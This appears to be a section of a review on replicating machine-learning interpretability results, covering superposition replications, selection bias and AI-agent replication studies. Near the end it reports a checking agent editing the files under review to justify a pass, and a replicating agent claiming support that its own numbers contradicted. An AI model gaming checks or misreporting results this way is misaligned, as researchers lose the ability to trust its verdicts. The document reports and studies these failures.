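In all seven cases where the interpretation changed, the original measurements held or nobody disputed them. For example, linear colour probes do fail on the Othello network. The original researchers had inferred more than their measurements could show.

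In toy models, a published explanation is more likely to be wrong than the result it explains. Anyone can retrain a small network from several random seeds, so a fluke is easy to catch, but a wrong explanation can go unnoticed however many times the same plot is reproduced. Selection also contributes, because researchers have nothing to re-explain when a result fails to reproduce, so re-analyses mostly cover results that did.

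The clearest numerical disagreement is the unexplained mismatch in Jermyn's replication of the memorisation paper. Hobbhahn also worked on that paper. In his comment below the superposition paper by Elhage and colleagues, he reports replicating most of its findings.

Some of the seven new interpretations may be wrong. Later researchers challenged at least two of them: the coset account and the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza.

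### What the six superposition reports can show

The six superposition reports are the only sample here with a clear boundary, since they all appear below the same paper. None overturned a core result. Three added results about the model itself: Sachan on activation functions, McGrath on the two-feature case, and Jermyn's group on avoiding superposition. Hobbhahn also ran extra experiments, but they concern the follow-up paper.

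Six successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. If 40 percent of such attempts failed, six independent attempts would still all succeed about 5 percent of the time ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$). The sample also wasn't random, because the authors had invited most of the commenters.

The published comments may also understate what the replications contributed. The first replicators worked from an early draft, so the authors could have fixed any mistakes before publication without readers seeing them. The acknowledgements credit Sachan and McGrath with questions and further investigations that helped clarify the authors' understanding of the phase change, partly in the paper itself.

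Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, used a mathematical argument, with no new experiment, to explain in the same comment section why the features' shares of a dimension roughly add up to the number of dimensions. When the directions are evenly spread, each share is close to a leverage score, a standard measure of how much one row contributes to a matrix. Leverage scores always add up to the matrix's rank.

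### Why nobody knows the true rate

Calculating the true rate would require a list of everyone who tried, including those who never wrote anything up. Leaving out the unpublished attempts could distort the rate. Suppose 100 learners try to replicate a paper. Ninety get only the published plots, five find something new, and five fail. Nine of the 90 publish their work, as do four of the five with a new finding and one of the five who failed. Of the 14 published reports, 29 percent contain something new, compared with 5 percent of all attempts.

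Failed replications are especially likely to go unreported when the replicator is a beginner, who will usually blame their own code and may give up before finding out whether it was at fault.

Famous papers also get more attention. Seven of the 20 attempts repeat the superposition paper and four concern Othello. *Position* (2025), which proposes that machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, lists prominent papers that other researchers publicly contested. One won an outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. This list doesn't measure how common mistakes are in papers that nobody checks.

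People who replicate a result are often close to the original work, as Schiefer was for superposition and Heimersheim was for compressed computation. Insiders may know where a result is weakest, as Heimersheim's case suggests, but they can also share assumptions that an outsider would question. A count of replications doesn't distinguish between those done by insiders and those done by outsiders.

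### Rates elsewhere in machine learning

The best-known figure for machine learning comes from Edward Raff, who reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of the 255 papers he attempted (63.5 percent) without using their authors' code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares this with large replication projects that reproduced 36 percent of tested results in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics.

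These percentages can't be used to rank the fields, because a psychologist has to recruit new participants, whose behaviour varies, while someone reimplementing a machine-learning paper can often use the same dataset. Raff's figure also comes from a single replication effort and predates coding agents, so it is a historical reference point rather than an estimate for a learner starting now.

The annual Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge doesn't provide an updated rate, because participants choose their own papers and reviewers select which reports to accept. Reviewers also look for new insight, which favours replications that extend the original work over those that only confirm it.

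In 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS, another leading conference. *MLRC 2026* invites tests of published claims "whether they confirm, partially replicate, or fail to reproduce prior results". This policy could reduce the bias if reviewers follow it, but participants will still choose which papers to test.

### What happens when AI agents do the replicating

AI agents can attempt every paper in a chosen sample, which removes some of the selection bias. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers set in advance one central result to reproduce, how close the agents had to get for a match, and a limit on computing time.

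The best agent reproduced 41 percent of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27 percent for papers without weights, where the agent had to train the model, and 15 percent for papers without code. The drop is consistent with reimplementation being harder than rerunning existing code, but the three groups contain different papers, so missing code may not explain all of it. Across all agents and papers, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded.

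A failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. The failed runs used only 29 percent of their computing budget on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent's main mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results don't show what those companies' agents could do.

Salunkhe and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, grade the runs from logs and saved outputs. It gave zero to any run that had copied its number from the paper. Three people shared the grading of the same runs without seeing the model's scores. Their verdicts on which runs had succeeded matched the model's with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

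The meaning of a success rate depends heavily on whether the targets were fixed in advance. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, agents matched all 158 of their recorded targets. But repeated runs divided the papers into different targets and used different rules for accepting evidence, so the perfect score is hard to compare with the 41 percent.

How often replications find errors or new results also depends on which papers are chosen. In CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark, agents rerun released code only from papers whose results are known to be reproducible. Agents now score so highly that accuracy no longer distinguishes them well, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* warns that shortcuts may make the scores misleading.

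The largest bulk replication was a 19-day event organised by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and the research site AlphaXiv. Its 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12 percent. At least one claim was false or contested in 23 percent of the papers, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242.

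Missing files and scaled-down experiments left many other cases inconclusive. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to label reduced experiments as "toy" rather than present them as full reproductions. Replications of toy-model papers rarely need to be scaled down, because the original experiments are already small.

The confirmed errors included a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code. In another case, padding tokens, which fill short inputs to a standard length, distorted an evaluation. An automated judge assessed the agents' records, and the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, some of which turned out to be wrong.

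SAI, a company that reviews research with AI agents, examined the 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) reports that 92 of them made at least five testable claims. Of these, the agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80 percent in only eight. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) gives the same counts, but out of 105 completed replications.

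程 cautions that a failed reproduction is not evidence of fraud. Common causes of failure were missing files and broken software, and four papers depended on models that are no longer available. Some discrepancies were more serious. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31 percent.

Cost limits this kind of checking. 机器之心 reports a median cost of about $8,900 to fully replicate one of these papers, and more than $100,000 for 17 of them. Toy models cost far less to retrain.

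Auditing a paper's code takes less work than repeating every experiment. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 papers at random and had an agent compare each one with its code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code, mostly missing code or differences between the method described and the method implemented. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect and a further 8.3 percent trivial. This suggests that most of the reported discrepancies are real, but they don't always change a paper's conclusion.

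### Agents and interpretability claims

*The Story is Not the Science* comes closest to measuring error rates in interpretability. Bai and colleagues used an agent to check 30 pieces of research: ten replications and ten open-ended projects by AI agents, and ten repositories written by people. More than 90 percent had at least one reproducibility failure. Even a missing package or a notebook that wouldn't open counted as a failure, so the figure doesn't show how many reached false conclusions.

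Human reviewers found 87 problems in the same material. The checking agent caught 67 of them and reported 51 more. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

One of the agents' replications shows why someone has to check the results as well as the written conclusion. The agent was trying to reproduce the circuit for choosing between two names, and it reported strong support for the published account. But its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's original preference for the right name, which means it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion from its training data.

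Adding more AI judges may not solve this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine model judges that made the same mistakes so often that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared agents' explanations of six published circuits with human explanations and found that apparent agreement hid problems with the evaluation. The toy-model cases suggest one reason for caution, which is that the published explanation may itself be wrong. An evaluator who used the 2023 account of permutation networks as the answer key would have marked an agent right for reporting matrix multiplication and wrong for reporting cosets.
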